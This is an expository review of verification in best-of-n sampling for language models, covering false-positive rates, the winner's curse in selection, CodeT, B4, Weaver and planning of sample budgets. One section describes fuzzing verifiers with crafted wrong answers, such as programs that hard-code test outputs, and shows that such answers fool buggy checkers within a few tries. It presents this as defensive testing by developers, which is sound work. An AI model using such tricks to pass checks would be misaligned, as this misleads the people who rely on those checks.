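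No method can make up for an unrepresentative pilot. In another test, Iyengar treated 175 published SWE-bench systems as separate attempts at each issue and predicted their combined coverage from a few of them. With small pilots of the oldest systems, every method's forecasts were far too low because the later systems were much stronger.

### Searching for errors that a pilot misses

A flaw that affects one candidate in 1,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in a sample of 300 candidates. A large search will still find a candidate with the flaw, and if the flaw raises that candidate's score, the search will submit it. A developer can look for such flaws in advance by writing wrong answers designed to pass the verifier, or by automating the process, which programmers call fuzzing.

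In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed verifiers for arithmetic answers, small Python functions and tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software). The fuzzer starts from a task with a known answer and alters a response in a chosen way. For example, it may write a program that prints the expected result instead of returning it, or one that contains only the outputs needed for the visible tests. It then runs the verifier and a stricter reference on each response and records where they disagree.

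Ray first tried this on verifiers with deliberate bugs, which accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. These shares depend on the mixture of alterations, so they are not false positive rates for any real generator. They are useful for identifying which kinds of wrong answer pass. The developer can then count how often the generator writes answers of that kind, and fix the check if those answers are common or the search is large enough to reach them.

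In the same test of existing open-source checkers, the answer checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer, so accepting them counts as an error only under Ray's stricter rule. Another checker, based on the algebra library SymPy, accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all the responses, compared with 90% for math-verify. A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it couldn't read any of them. A count of zero false positives should therefore be reported with the share of responses the verifier could read and the share of correct responses it accepted.

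An attacker needs very few attempts to find such gaps. Ray's search, which chose from a fixed set of response templates with only the verdicts as feedback, fooled the buggy arithmetic checker within two tries in 94 of 100 trials.

### Choosing an answer or solving the question again

Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges often solve the problem themselves and then look for a candidate that matches their answer. If a strong judge raises accuracy this way, the developer is paying for n candidates from a weak model to get an answer the strong model would have given alone.

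*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) uses two controls to separate a verifier's ability to select among candidates from its ability to solve the question itself. The first runs the verifier on the same questions without the candidates and subtracts that accuracy from its accuracy with them. The difference is called the Selection Increment. The second gives credit only if the verifier's answer appears among the candidates, because some verifiers gave answers that matched none of them, in up to about 13% of cases.

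The experiments used multiple-choice questions about long videos, with eight answers per question from Qwen3.5-27B. The table shows three of the results.

| | Phi-3.5 on Video-Holmes | GPT-5.6 Sol on Video-Holmes | Muse Spark 1.1 on TempCompass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier answering alone | 32.5% | 54.1% | 88.3% |
| Verifier choosing among candidates | 51.8% | 62.0% | 87.2% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 58.9% | 58.9% | 79.2% |

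Muse Spark beat the majority vote by eight points on TempCompass, but it was slightly more accurate without seeing the candidates, so a developer could have skipped the search. Phi-3.5 gained 19 points from seeing the candidates but still finished seven points below the majority vote, which needs no verifier. It gained so much because it answered the questions poorly on its own, so a high Selection Increment (the gain from seeing the candidates) doesn't indicate a good verifier.

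GPT-5.6 Sol was the only one of the three to beat both alternatives, by eight points over its own answers and three over the vote. Coverage was 78.8%, so even this verifier missed a correct candidate on about one question in six. Its lead over the vote was no longer statistically significant after the researchers applied the stricter scoring and corrected for multiple comparisons.

The same controls would work for code. A developer could ask the judge to write the program itself, grade that program with the reference check, and compare it with the program the judge selects.

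### When the data that chose the winner also report its score

Even with perfect labels, a developer can overestimate a verifier's quality by using the same pilot to choose the verifier and to evaluate it. Suppose 20 judge prompts all have a true false positive rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on a different set of 100 wrong candidates. The lowest measured rate among the 20 will be about 1.4% on average, purely by luck. With a solve rate of 0.2 and t at 0.9, that rate implies a precision ceiling of 0.94, while the true ceiling is 0.82. The winner's curse that affects a verifier's choice among candidates also affects the developer's choice among verifiers.

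Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated the effect with options that all had a true accuracy of 59.6%. Each simulated developer scored every option on the same 500 items and reported the best score.

| Options tried | Reported score too high by | Declared better than an equal rival that tried 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76% |
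| 50 | 4.0 points | 94% |

So a developer who tries 50 settings will nearly always appear to beat an equally good rival who tries three. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues split the items at random, use one part to weigh the settings and the other to score them, and average over several splits. In the simulation, this kept the average error within 0.4 points.

Smaller samples make the problem much worse, and so can dividing them among the systems being compared. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compared eight configurations of a small Qwen model using 64 MMLU-Pro questions in total. On average, the best reported score was 3.1 points too high when all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, and 18.9 points too high when each answered its own eight. Separate questions leave fewer for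 each configuration, and one configuration can win just by drawing easy ones. Competing verifiers should therefore judge the same candidates.

Repeated tuning on one small set has a similar effect. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping each change that scored better on a fixed set of items. The final score on that set was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on new items when the set had 16 items, and one to five points above when it had 256. Repeatedly adjusting a judge's prompt by hand until it does well on the pilot is the same kind of loop.

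Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and the final instructions on 64 items never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported improvement. A single estimate was still off by about six points, so 64 fresh items are enough to correct a large exaggeration but too few to confirm a gain of two or three points.

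## Reducing bias with better and more varied checks

A different check can remove a false positive that recurs on every run of the original check, which rerunning that check cannot do, but only if the new check rejects wrong candidates that the original accepts.

### What another check adds

In the earlier example, the task has a solve rate of 0.2 and the test suite accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones, for a precision ceiling of 0.82. A developer adds a model judge with the same two acceptance rates and submits only candidates that pass both checks. If the judge also accepts 90% of the correct candidates that pass the tests, 81% of correct candidates pass both.

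The gain depends on how many wrong candidates pass both. If the false positives are independent, the share is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, and the ceiling rises to

(0.2 × 0.81) / (0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.0025) = 0.99.

If 3% of wrong candidates pass both, the ceiling is only 0.87.

Passing the tests raises the odds that a candidate is correct from 1:4 to 4.5:1. Passing the judge as well multiplies these odds by the judge's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate, both measured only on candidates that have passed the tests. If the judge's errors are independent of the tests' errors, this ratio is 0.9/0.05, or 18. With the overlap, the judge accepts three of every five wrong candidates that pass the tests, so the ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

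A less accurate judge can therefore be the better addition. A judge that accepts 30% of all wrong candidates, independently of the tests, triples the odds and gives a ceiling of 0.93. A developer can compare possible additions in a pilot by running each on the wrong candidates that passed the tests.

| Candidates drawn | Tests alone | Tests and judge, independent false positives | Tests and judge, 3% of wrong candidates pass both |
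|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| No limit | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

With five candidates or fewer, the judge does not help even if its errors are independent, because it also rejects correct programs. Adding a third check that accepts the same 3% of wrong candidates and 90% of correct ones would lower the ceiling from 0.87 to 0.86. Accepting candidates that pass either the tests or the judge would lower the ceiling to 0.72 if false positives were independent and to 0.78 with the overlap.

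This is why tests and a judge together did better than either alone on SWE-bench Verified, while repeated votes from similar judges added little.

### CodeT: agreement between programs and tests

When a model has written the tests, some of them are wrong, and requiring a program to pass all of them may reject every correct one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, proposed using agreement among the programs to decide which tests to trust. The method has four steps:

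1. Have the model write many programs for the task and, separately, many tests.
2. Run every program on every test.
3. Group the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. Multiply the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and submit any program from the group with the highest product.

In this example, programs A and B are correct, and tests 4 and 5 are wrong.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | CodeT score of its group |
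|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| C | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| D | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | 1 × 2 = 2 |

Simply counting passes would select program C, which passes both wrong tests. CodeT selects A or B.

CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that two wrong programs rarely agree by chance. The second assumption fails when a task makes a particular mistake likely. In the earlier task of removing every number that occurs more than once from a list, suppose 30 of 100 programs are correct, 50 keep one copy of each repeated number, and 20 make scattered mistakes. Of the 12 tests, four are right, six make the same mistake as the 50 programs, and two use lists without repeats, which both the correct programs and those 50 pass.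 The correct group scores 30 × 6 = 180 and the group of 50 scores 50 × 8 = 400, so CodeT submits a wrong program.

Drawing more programs makes this failure more likely. In *B4*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024) proved that with a fixed set of tests, the outcome depends on each group's share of programs multiplied by the number of tests it passes. If a wrong group has a larger product than the correct one, the probability that it scores higher approaches 1 as the number of programs grows. Here the products are 0.5 × 8 = 4 for the misreading and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for the correct group. If the correct group has the largest product, CodeT's accuracy approaches 1 instead.

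Counting passes has a different weakness, which is that a wrong program can pass more tests than any correct one if some of the tests are wrong. A large enough search will eventually find such a program, and accuracy then falls to zero, as it did when the search submitted the fastest passing program. *B4* also contains a proof that the accuracy of counting passes falls towards zero as the number of wrong programs grows, but the proof counts a tie between a correct program and a wrong one as a failure. If every test is right, a wrong program can do no better than tie, and choosing at random among the tied programs gives the usual precision ceiling.

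CodeT raised the accuracy of an early OpenAI coding model on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8% in 2022. Galanti and colleagues later compared it with counting passes, using the same programs and tests. On MBPP+ with 50 candidates, CodeT was 6.1 points better for the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model (1.5 billion parameters) but only 0.8 points better for the largest (32 billion), a difference that could be due to chance. On HumanEval+ none of the differences was clearly above zero, and on LiveCodeBench counting passes sometimes did better.

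### B4: a probability for each group

CodeT's score is a rule of thumb. *B4* replaces it with a probability calculation. For each group, the method supposes that its programs are the only correct ones, which means that the tests they pass are right and all the others are wrong. It then calculates how well this supposition explains the whole table of passes and failures:

score = B(n₁ + 1, m₁ − n₁ + 1) × B(n₀ + 1, m₀ − n₀ + β) × B(g + α, N − g + 1) × B(h + α, M − h + 1).

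Here the group contains g of the N programs and passes h of the M tests. The programs outside the group have m₁ results on those h tests, n₁ of them passes, and m₀ results on the remaining tests, n₀ of them passes. B is the beta function, which comes from averaging over an unknown probability. The name comes from the four beta functions in the formula.

The developer chooses α and β. A large α favours groups with many programs and many passed tests. A large β lowers the score when the supposition would mean that wrong programs often pass wrong tests. Chen, Hong and colleagues found on HumanEval that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, because the program and the test would have to contain the same mistake. Wrong programs passed right tests at widely varying rates.

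With α and β both set to 10, the group containing programs A and B in the table above scores 1.20 × 10⁻¹². Program C scores 1.15 × 10⁻¹³, about a tenth as much, and D scores 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵. In tests with five models and three benchmarks, B4's average relative improvement over the best older rule was up to 12%, and it reached 50% in the hardest settings, where few programs were correct. A 50% relative improvement could mean going from 10% accuracy to 15%.

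B4 does not solve the problem of a common wrong program. It assumes that wrong programs pass or fail each test independently of one another. Under that assumption, 50 programs are unlikely to share the same mistake, so the table is better explained by supposing that they are correct. B4 therefore also prefers the wrong group in the misreading example. The mistake cannot be detected from the table alone, because the table would be just as plausible if the 50 programs were right and the 30 were wrong. Correcting the choice requires other evidence, such as a trusted example from the user.

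More precise calculation does not help either. As a shortcut, B4 treats all the programs in a group as correct or wrong together. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, derived the exact probability that each program is correct under the same assumptions. With B4's default settings, these exact probabilities changed no selections in 2,421 comparisons on 807 tables of test results, or in 4,035 comparisons on 1,345 tables from a separate archive. Across 80 other combinations of settings, the top choice on the separate archive changed in 85 of 107,600 comparisons. Four of those changes raised the expected accuracy and five lowered it. Improvements to B4 therefore have to come from better settings or better tests.

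### Where the accuracy goes

In October 2026, Galanti and colleagues measured how much accuracy a search loses to the selection rule, the tests and the generator. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote the tests and up to 500 programs per task, and CodeT chose among the programs. The researchers then calculated the accuracy of the best possible rule that uses the same test results. This ideal rule uses knowledge of which programs are correct, but it cannot separate programs that pass exactly the same tests.

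| Share of tasks | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT's accuracy | 77.5% | 84.1% | 26.3% | 54.7% |
| Accuracy of the ideal rule | 84.2% | 88.5% | 34.0% | 61.7% |
| Lost to the selection rule | 6.7% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 7.0% |
| Lost to the tests | 6.5% | 5.4% | 8.9% | 18.6% |
| Lost because no program was correct | 9.3% | 6.1% | 57.1% | 19.7% |

On BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve calls to many software libraries, the tests reduced accuracy more than twice as much as the selection rule did. Correct and wrong programs often got the same results on every test. On LiveCodeBench, the generator was the main problem, since 57% of tasks had no correct program among the 500.

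The loss attributed to the selection rule is the most that a better rule could recover. In the misreading example, the tests separate the correct programs from the wrong ones, so the ideal rule would select a correct program, but a real rule would have no information about which group is correct.

Better tests than CodeT's exist for BigCodeBench. With 50 candidates from the same model, choosing by a visible portion of the benchmark's own tests gave 67.8% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for CodeT. Galanti and colleagues tried using a larger model to write the tests on two other benchmarks, but it made little difference. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter test writer with a 32-billion one changed CodeT's accuracy by 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+. The larger model's tests apparently still did not check the behaviour that would have exposed the remaining wrong programs.

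### Writing more tests

An inexpensive way to improve a weak set of tests is to write more of them. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 programs for each HumanEval+ task, had another model write 100 tests, and selected the program that passed the most. Each test was a small set of inputs and expected outputs, and a program passed only if it got all of them right.

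Increasing the number of tests per task from one to 100 consistently raised accuracy. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, the gain was about 11 points for programs from Llama-3-8B and five for programs from the stronger Llama-3-70B. The gains were larger on harder problems. With one test per task, Gemma-2-27B was a much worse test writer than Llama-3.1-70B, but with 100 tests it did about as well.

With one combination of models, sampling more programs lowered accuracy. Ma and colleagues suggest that a larger search finds more incorrect programs that pass the tests, as the theorem on counting passes also predicts when some tests are wrong.

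They then trained CodeRM-8B, a small model that writes tests. To make its training data, they had Llama-3.1-70B write tests for problems with known solutions and use error messages to repair the faulty ones. They kept only tests that accepted the known solution and rejected wrong programs written by a weaker model. This filter targets both kinds of verifier error. The table shows the accuracy of the selected programs.

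| Selection method | HumanEval+, Llama-3-8B | HumanEval+, GPT-4o-mini | LiveCodeBench, Llama-3-8B | LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random program | 53.6% | 83.0% | 12.0% | 34.8% |
| CodeT | 65.3% | 85.3% | 12.6% | 35.1% |
| Tests from Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 85.5% | 13.3% | 38.6% |
| Tests from CodeRM-8B | 72.0% | 86.4% | 15.2% | 39.2% |

CodeRM-8B matched or beat the much larger model that wrote its training data. Ma and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict each problem's difficulty, so that hard problems could get more tests from the same total budget. This added at most about half a point.

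These gains seem to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that going from five tests to 30 hardly helped when the prompt contained a false statement. The difference is probably that more tests average out separate mistakes in the expected outputs, but not a misunderstanding or omission that all the tests share.

### Searching for inputs on which programs disagree

For a hard problem, working out the right output for a test can be as difficult as solving the problem. A search can avoid this by running all the candidates on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. For each input, every candidate in the largest group with identical outputs gets a vote, and the search submits the candidate with the most votes.

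This works only if the inputs make correct and wrong programs behave differently, which few random inputs do. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared random inputs with inputs from the benchmarks' own test suites, ignoring the suites' expected outputs. On USACO, a set of USA Computing Olympiad problems, 16 test-suite inputs gave much better selections than 64 random ones. Test-suite inputs also did better on LiveCodeBench and on OJBench, a harder set of competition problems.

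The researchers then trained an agent to find inputs on which two candidate programs give different outputs. The agent receives the problem and both programs, runs them, studies how they behave, and writes a short program that generates an input. It earns a reward of 1 if the outputs differ, 0 if they match, and −1 if the input breaks the problem's rules. Invalid inputs carry a penalty because correct programs may disagree on them. Before this reinforcement learning, the agent learned from about 60,000 successful examples produced by a larger model.

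The next table shows accuracy after selecting from 64 programs written by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each method that used generated inputs or tests could use up to 512 of them per problem. The ICPC-Eval problems come from university programming contests, and the Codeforces problems come from a website that hosts programming contests.

| Selection method | USACO | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | ICPC-Eval | Codeforces |
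|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random program | 62.8% | 66.2% | 28.9% | 16.6% | 33.2% |
| CodeT | 69.8% | 70.5% | 32.1% | 21.3% | 40.1% |
| CodeRM | 68.4% | 71.4% | 31.3% | 18.5% | 42.3% |
| Random inputs | 70.2% | 70.4% | 34.1% | 22.2% | 40.1% |
| Agent's inputs | 74.5% | 73.7% | 34.9% | 25.8% | 46.4% |

The agent's inputs gave the best result on every benchmark, though they beat random inputs by less than a point on OJBench. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of inputs, the agent's inputs beat the benchmark's own inputs on USACO but did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench and OJBench.

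Training the agent improved the results. When Ma and colleagues used 64 inputs per problem to choose among programs from the larger Qwen3-235B, the trained 30-billion-parameter agent reached 82.4% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 78.8% for an untrained model of the same size and 79.5% for the untrained 235-billion-parameter model.

The comparison gives each method the same number of inputs but not the same amount of computation. Each of the agent's 512 inputs required a separate run in which it could execute code several times, whereas one short program can produce many random inputs. The results therefore do not show whether the agent is the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

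The final choice still depends on a vote, so this method can also fail when many programs share the same misreading of the problem. It does well on hard problems because wrong programs often produce different outputs from one another, which lets a minority of correct programs form the largest group.

An input on which programs disagree can be valuable without a vote, because a person or a trusted program can work out the right answer for that one case. In an example from the paper, the task is to remove pairs of neighbouring numbers from a list to make the sum of the differences within the pairs as large as possible. Two programs had passed all the benchmark's tests, but the agent found that they returned different answers, 159 and 167, for the list [98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96]. The best allowed total is 159, from the pairs 98 and 77, 86 and 25, and then 2 and 79, which become neighbours once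 86 and 25 are gone. The program that returned 167 did not properly enforce the rule that paired numbers must be neighbours. Adding this input and its correct output to the test suite would permanently remove the false positive.

### Weaver: weighting weak verifiers

When no tests are available, a developer may have several judges and reward models of unknown quality. Averaging their scores gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one, but measuring each verifier's accuracy takes many labels. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduces *Weaver*, a method that estimates the verifiers' accuracies largely from how often they agree, then gives the more accurate ones more weight.

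How often verifiers agree can reveal how accurate they are. Suppose three pass-or-fail verifiers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on both correct and wrong candidates, and their errors are independent. The 90% and 80% verifiers agree on 74% of candidates, because they are both right on 72% and both wrong on 2%. The 90% and 70% verifiers agree on 66%, and the 80% and 70% verifiers on 62%.

A developer who sees only these agreement rates can work backwards. Let c be twice a verifier's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. For any two verifiers, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their c values. The three products here are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the best verifier,

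c² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64,

so c is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The calculation uses no labels, apart from the assumption that the verifiers are right more often than not. If correct and wrong candidates are equally common, the best weight for each verdict is the logarithm of the odds that the verifier is right, which gives 2.2, 1.4 and 0.8 for the three verifiers.

Real judges and reward models score on different scales, and some are too inaccurate to include, so the method also has to put the scores on a common scale and discard the poor verifiers. A small labelled sample can help with both steps.

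Shared errors can make the estimates badly wrong. Suppose one verifier is right 90% of the time, and two others are right 70% of the time but always agree with each other. The products are then 0.32, 0.32 and 1, and the same calculation puts the accuracy of the two identical verifiers at 100% and that of the best verifier at 66%. The calculation can't tell whether verifiers agree because they are accurate or because they share a bias. CodeT has the same weakness, so it can fail when a wrong program is common.

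Iyengar tested Weaver's published scores on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, always submitting the highest-scoring answer. On MATH-500, accuracy was between 86% and 93% with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with roughly 81% when model judges selected the answer. On the science questions in GPQA, the same method reached about 43%, while a single call to a randomly chosen judge gave 46% to 49%.

Iyengar's experiment does not show why the GPQA result was poor. The verifiers may share more errors on science questions, or their highest scores may be unreliable even if their scores are reasonable on average. The selection rule also differed, because the search submitted the answer Weaver scored highest but chose at random among the answers the judge accepted. Developers should compare a weighted combination with a single judge in a pilot before relying on the combination for a new kind of task.

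## Setting sample counts, thresholds and stopping rules

A developer who can't improve the verifier can still decide how many candidates to draw, how high a score to require and when to give up. The right settings depend on how much harm a wrong submission does.

### When to submit and when to stop

As before, let a correct submission be worth 1, a wrong one −c, and no submission 0. By the break-even rule, submitting an accepted candidate is better than not submitting only if precision is above c/(1 + c), which is 0.8 when c is 4. Equivalently, the odds that the candidate is correct must be better than c to 1.

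The odds that an accepted candidate is correct are (p/(1 − p)) × (t/f), where p is the task's solve rate, t is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct candidates, and f is the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. If t is 0.9 and f is 0.05, t/f is 18. If a wrong submission loses four times what a correct one gains, submitting is then worthwhile only on tasks where p is above 18%.

For a new task, p is usually unknown, but each rejection lowers the estimate of p and therefore the chance that the next accepted candidate is correct. The table shows this effect for the same verifier when all solve rates from 0 to 1 are equally common.

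| Attempt | Estimated solve rate before the attempt | Chance that an accepted candidate is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 37% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 28% | 87.4% |
| 5 | 19% | 80.5% |
| 6 | 16% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 67.1% |
| 20 | 5% | 50.3% |

At a cost of 4, the search should make up to five attempts, then stop and submit nothing. The limit is 20 attempts at a cost of 1, ten at 2, and two at 9. At a cost of 19, the search shouldn't make even one attempt.

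A decision to stop doesn't need to be revisited, because the figures in the last column only fall. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) prove in *More Bang for the Buck* that, if t is greater than f, each rejection lowers the probability of drawing and accepting a correct candidate, however solve rates vary between tasks.

The search should stop earlier once computing costs are included. An attempt is worth tp − cf(1 − p) on average, using the current estimate of p. With c = 4, the fourth attempt in the table is worth 0.046 and the fifth 0.005. If generating a candidate costs 1% of the value of a correct answer, the search should stop after the fourth attempt.

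The rule can fail if the verifier is much weaker on some tasks than on others. Suppose every task has a solve rate of 0.2 and t is always 0.9, but f is zero on half the tasks and 0.5 on the rest. A candidate that passes on the first attempt is correct only 47% of the time, because most early passes come from the tasks where f is 0.5, while one that passes after five rejections is correct 93% of the time. A developer should therefore check in the pilot whether precision falls as the number of rejections rises.

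### Choosing a configuration from a pilot

In October 2026, Iyengar described SPLIT, a planner for dividing a fixed budget between generating candidates and checking them. Its inputs are a labelled pilot (typically 8 to 64 candidates per task), the verifier's verdicts or scores, and the price of each candidate and each verifier call.

SPLIT compares a list of configurations. In Iyengar's experiments, these included single generators and pairs of generators mixed in different proportions, with one, three, five or nine verifier calls per candidate. For each configuration, SPLIT calculates how many candidates fit the budget. If a verifier call uses as much of the budget as generating a candidate, a budget of 64 allows 32 candidates checked once each or six checked nine times each. SPLIT then predicts accuracy by averaging the success formula over the mix of tasks seen in the pilot, and picks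 the configuration with the highest prediction.

Iyengar fitted the planner on half of the tasks in each dataset and tested its choices on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost compared with the best configuration in hindsight, averaged over budgets.

| Method | Smallest loss in any setting | Largest loss in any setting |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.02 | 0.8 |
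| Always use the strongest generator | 0.9 | 12.7 |
| Use the generator with the most accuracy per unit of cost | 3.4 | 20.7 |
| Mix all generators equally | 2.3 | 16.7 |
| One judge call per candidate | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Nine judge calls per candidate | 1.7 | 3.8 |

Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. A single judge call was nearly ideal on MATH-500, where the judges made the same mistakes, but not on GPQA, where extra calls removed many false positives.

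Some of these comparisons overstate the planner's advantage. The strongest-generator rule lost about 12 points on MATH because the smallest budgets were too small for even one answer from Llama-3-70B, so it submitted nothing. A developer with that budget would use a smaller model. On CodeContests with real tests, SPLIT beat the same rule by only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

SPLIT's results also depend on which version is used. On SWE-bench, a version that assumed the same verifier error rates for every issue lost 2.4 points, while one that let the rates vary lost 0.3. Choosing between the two automatically, by checking their predictions against the pilot, lost 0.6.

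The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only needs to rank the configurations. On MATH, its largest forecast error averaged 11 points, but its choices lost only 0.5 points. Most of the forecast error came from differences between the two halves of the tasks, which affected every configuration similarly.

An estimate of the gain from mixing generators needs to account for generators failing on the same tasks. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B often failed on the same MATH problems, and their solve rates had a correlation of 0.80. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two would have added about five points. SPLIT predicted a gain of 2.4 points, and the actual gain was 1.6.

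SPLIT treats submitting nothing as no better than submitting a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, a developer could rank the configurations by predicted accuracy minus c times the predicted share of wrong submissions, where c is the penalty for a wrong submission. SPLIT's approach amounts to setting c to zero.

### Larger searches can use stricter cut-offs

A strict cut-off improves precision but rejects more correct candidates, so it needs a larger search. Suppose the solve rate is 0.3, and a lenient cut-off accepts 90% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones, while a strict one accepts 50% and 5%.

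| Candidates drawn | No verifier | Lenient cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The same thing happened in the earlier search on SWE-bench Verified, where discarding patches that the judge scored below 0.5 lowered single-attempt accuracy from 32.5% to 25.1%. SPLIT could use a cut-off of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, or none. It used no cut-off with one attempt, a lenient one with two, and a stricter one with four or more. Keeping the cut-off at 0.5 throughout lost 2.6 points on average.

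With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch did better than any of the cut-offs, and with 16 attempts the margin was 4.4 points. But this comparison again counts a missing patch as no better than a wrong one. If wrong patches do harm, a cut-off can be worthwhile even with one attempt. In the example above, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 reduced correct submissions by 7.4 points. If it also removed half of the wrong patches, it would be worthwhile whenever the harm from a wrong patch is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct one.

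### A new generator needs a new cut-off

A cut-off chosen for one generator may be too lenient or too strict for another. Iyengar used 19 reward models to verify MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-8B and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B. With the same cut-off for both generators, 16 of the reward models accepted a larger share of wrong answers from the stronger generator than from the weaker one. When Iyengar adjusted the cut-offs so that each reward model accepted 90% of each generator's correct answers, only nine accepted a larger share of the stronger generator's wrong answers, about what chance would produce.

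The stronger generator's answers tended to score higher whether right or wrong, so more of both passed the old cut-off. To recalibrate, a developer can label a pilot sample of its answers as right or wrong and set the cut-off so that nine in ten of the correct ones pass.

Accepting 90% of correct answers is a convenient target for comparing generators, but it isn't always the best setting. The break-even rule requires t/f to exceed c(1 − p)/p. With a penalty c of 4, t/f must exceed 16 when the solve rate p is 0.2, but only 2.7 when p is 0.6. A stronger generator can therefore justify a more lenient cut-off, provided the developer measures t and f again.

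### Moving on to another task

When many tasks share a sampling budget, draws saved on one task can be used on another. The simplest way to save draws is to stop as soon as the verifier accepts a candidate, since more draws can't raise accuracy under a pass-or-fail check. In Iyengar's simulations of CodeContests, this gave about the same accuracy with 5% to 25% less computation. Using the saved draws on unresolved tasks, and updating the plan after each rejection, raised accuracy by 0.56 points on average. The gain was small partly because the generators never solved most of the tasks.

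Meir and colleagues propose working in rounds. Each round makes one attempt at every remaining task, then removes the tasks where the verifier accepted the attempt. If nothing else is known about the tasks, the best next attempt is always on the task with the fewest rejections, because each rejection makes success on that task less likely.

They compared this with working on each task until it was solved, using the SWE-bench Lite attempts that Brown and colleagues released. To solve 10% of 266 issues, working in rounds took 182 attempts, while finishing each issue before starting the next took 6,448. Across all targets tested, rounds needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

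The alternative in this test is unusually wasteful because it can use its entire budget on one unsolvable issue. A search that allows each task up to n attempts makes the same attempts as n rounds. The advantage of rounds over a sensible per-task limit is that the developer doesn't have to choose n in advance.

False positives reduce the benefit of moving on from unsolved problems, because they also take hard problems out of the search. Meir and colleagues simulated a verifier that accepted 25% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones on GSM8K. With an average of one attempt per problem, finishing each problem before starting the next solved 67.5% of them, compared with 33.6% with a perfect verifier, because the search submitted wrong answers to hard problems and moved on. With three attempts per problem, both this method and moving on from unsolved problems levelled off at 90.3%,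 compared with about 99% with a perfect verifier. These figures don't penalize wrong submissions.

Knowing which tasks are hard makes it possible to plan better than by giving every task the same number of attempts. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) analyses how to assign attempts in advance when there is no verifier to stop the search. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, an attempt made after k others is useful only if it succeeds and they all failed, which has probability p(1 − p)^k. With nine attempts already assigned, a tenth has about a 4% chance of solving the task for the first time if p is 0.1. The chance is about 0.1% if p is 0.5, because an earlier attempt has almost certainly succeeded. It is also about 0.1% if p is 0.001, because any attempt is very unlikely to succeed.

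The common rule of giving harder tasks more attempts works only when the budget is large enough to solve most of the tasks. In Bae's tests, the best published version of the rule achieved at least half of the possible gain on task sets the model mostly solved, but at most 13% on hard sets, even when given the true solve rates.

With a verifier, Bae estimated difficulty from a related model's past results on the same tasks. On MATH, with an average of 16 attempts per problem, using these estimates raised the share of problems solved by the weak model Pythia-1.4B from 14% with equal rounds to 27%. Bae recommends Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible solve rate for each task and tries the task with the highest rate. It beat equal rounds only when the estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.3 to 0.4 with the true solve rates. Difficulty ratings that stronger models made from the problem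 text added at most 1.7 percentage points for the Pythia models.

This gain also depends on a low false-positive rate. For Pythia-1.4B, it fell from 11.1 points with a perfect verifier to 6.7 when the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers, and to 0.6 when it accepted 5%. At the 5% rate, equal rounds also stop spending attempts on hopeless problems, because the verifier eventually accepts a wrong answer to most of them.

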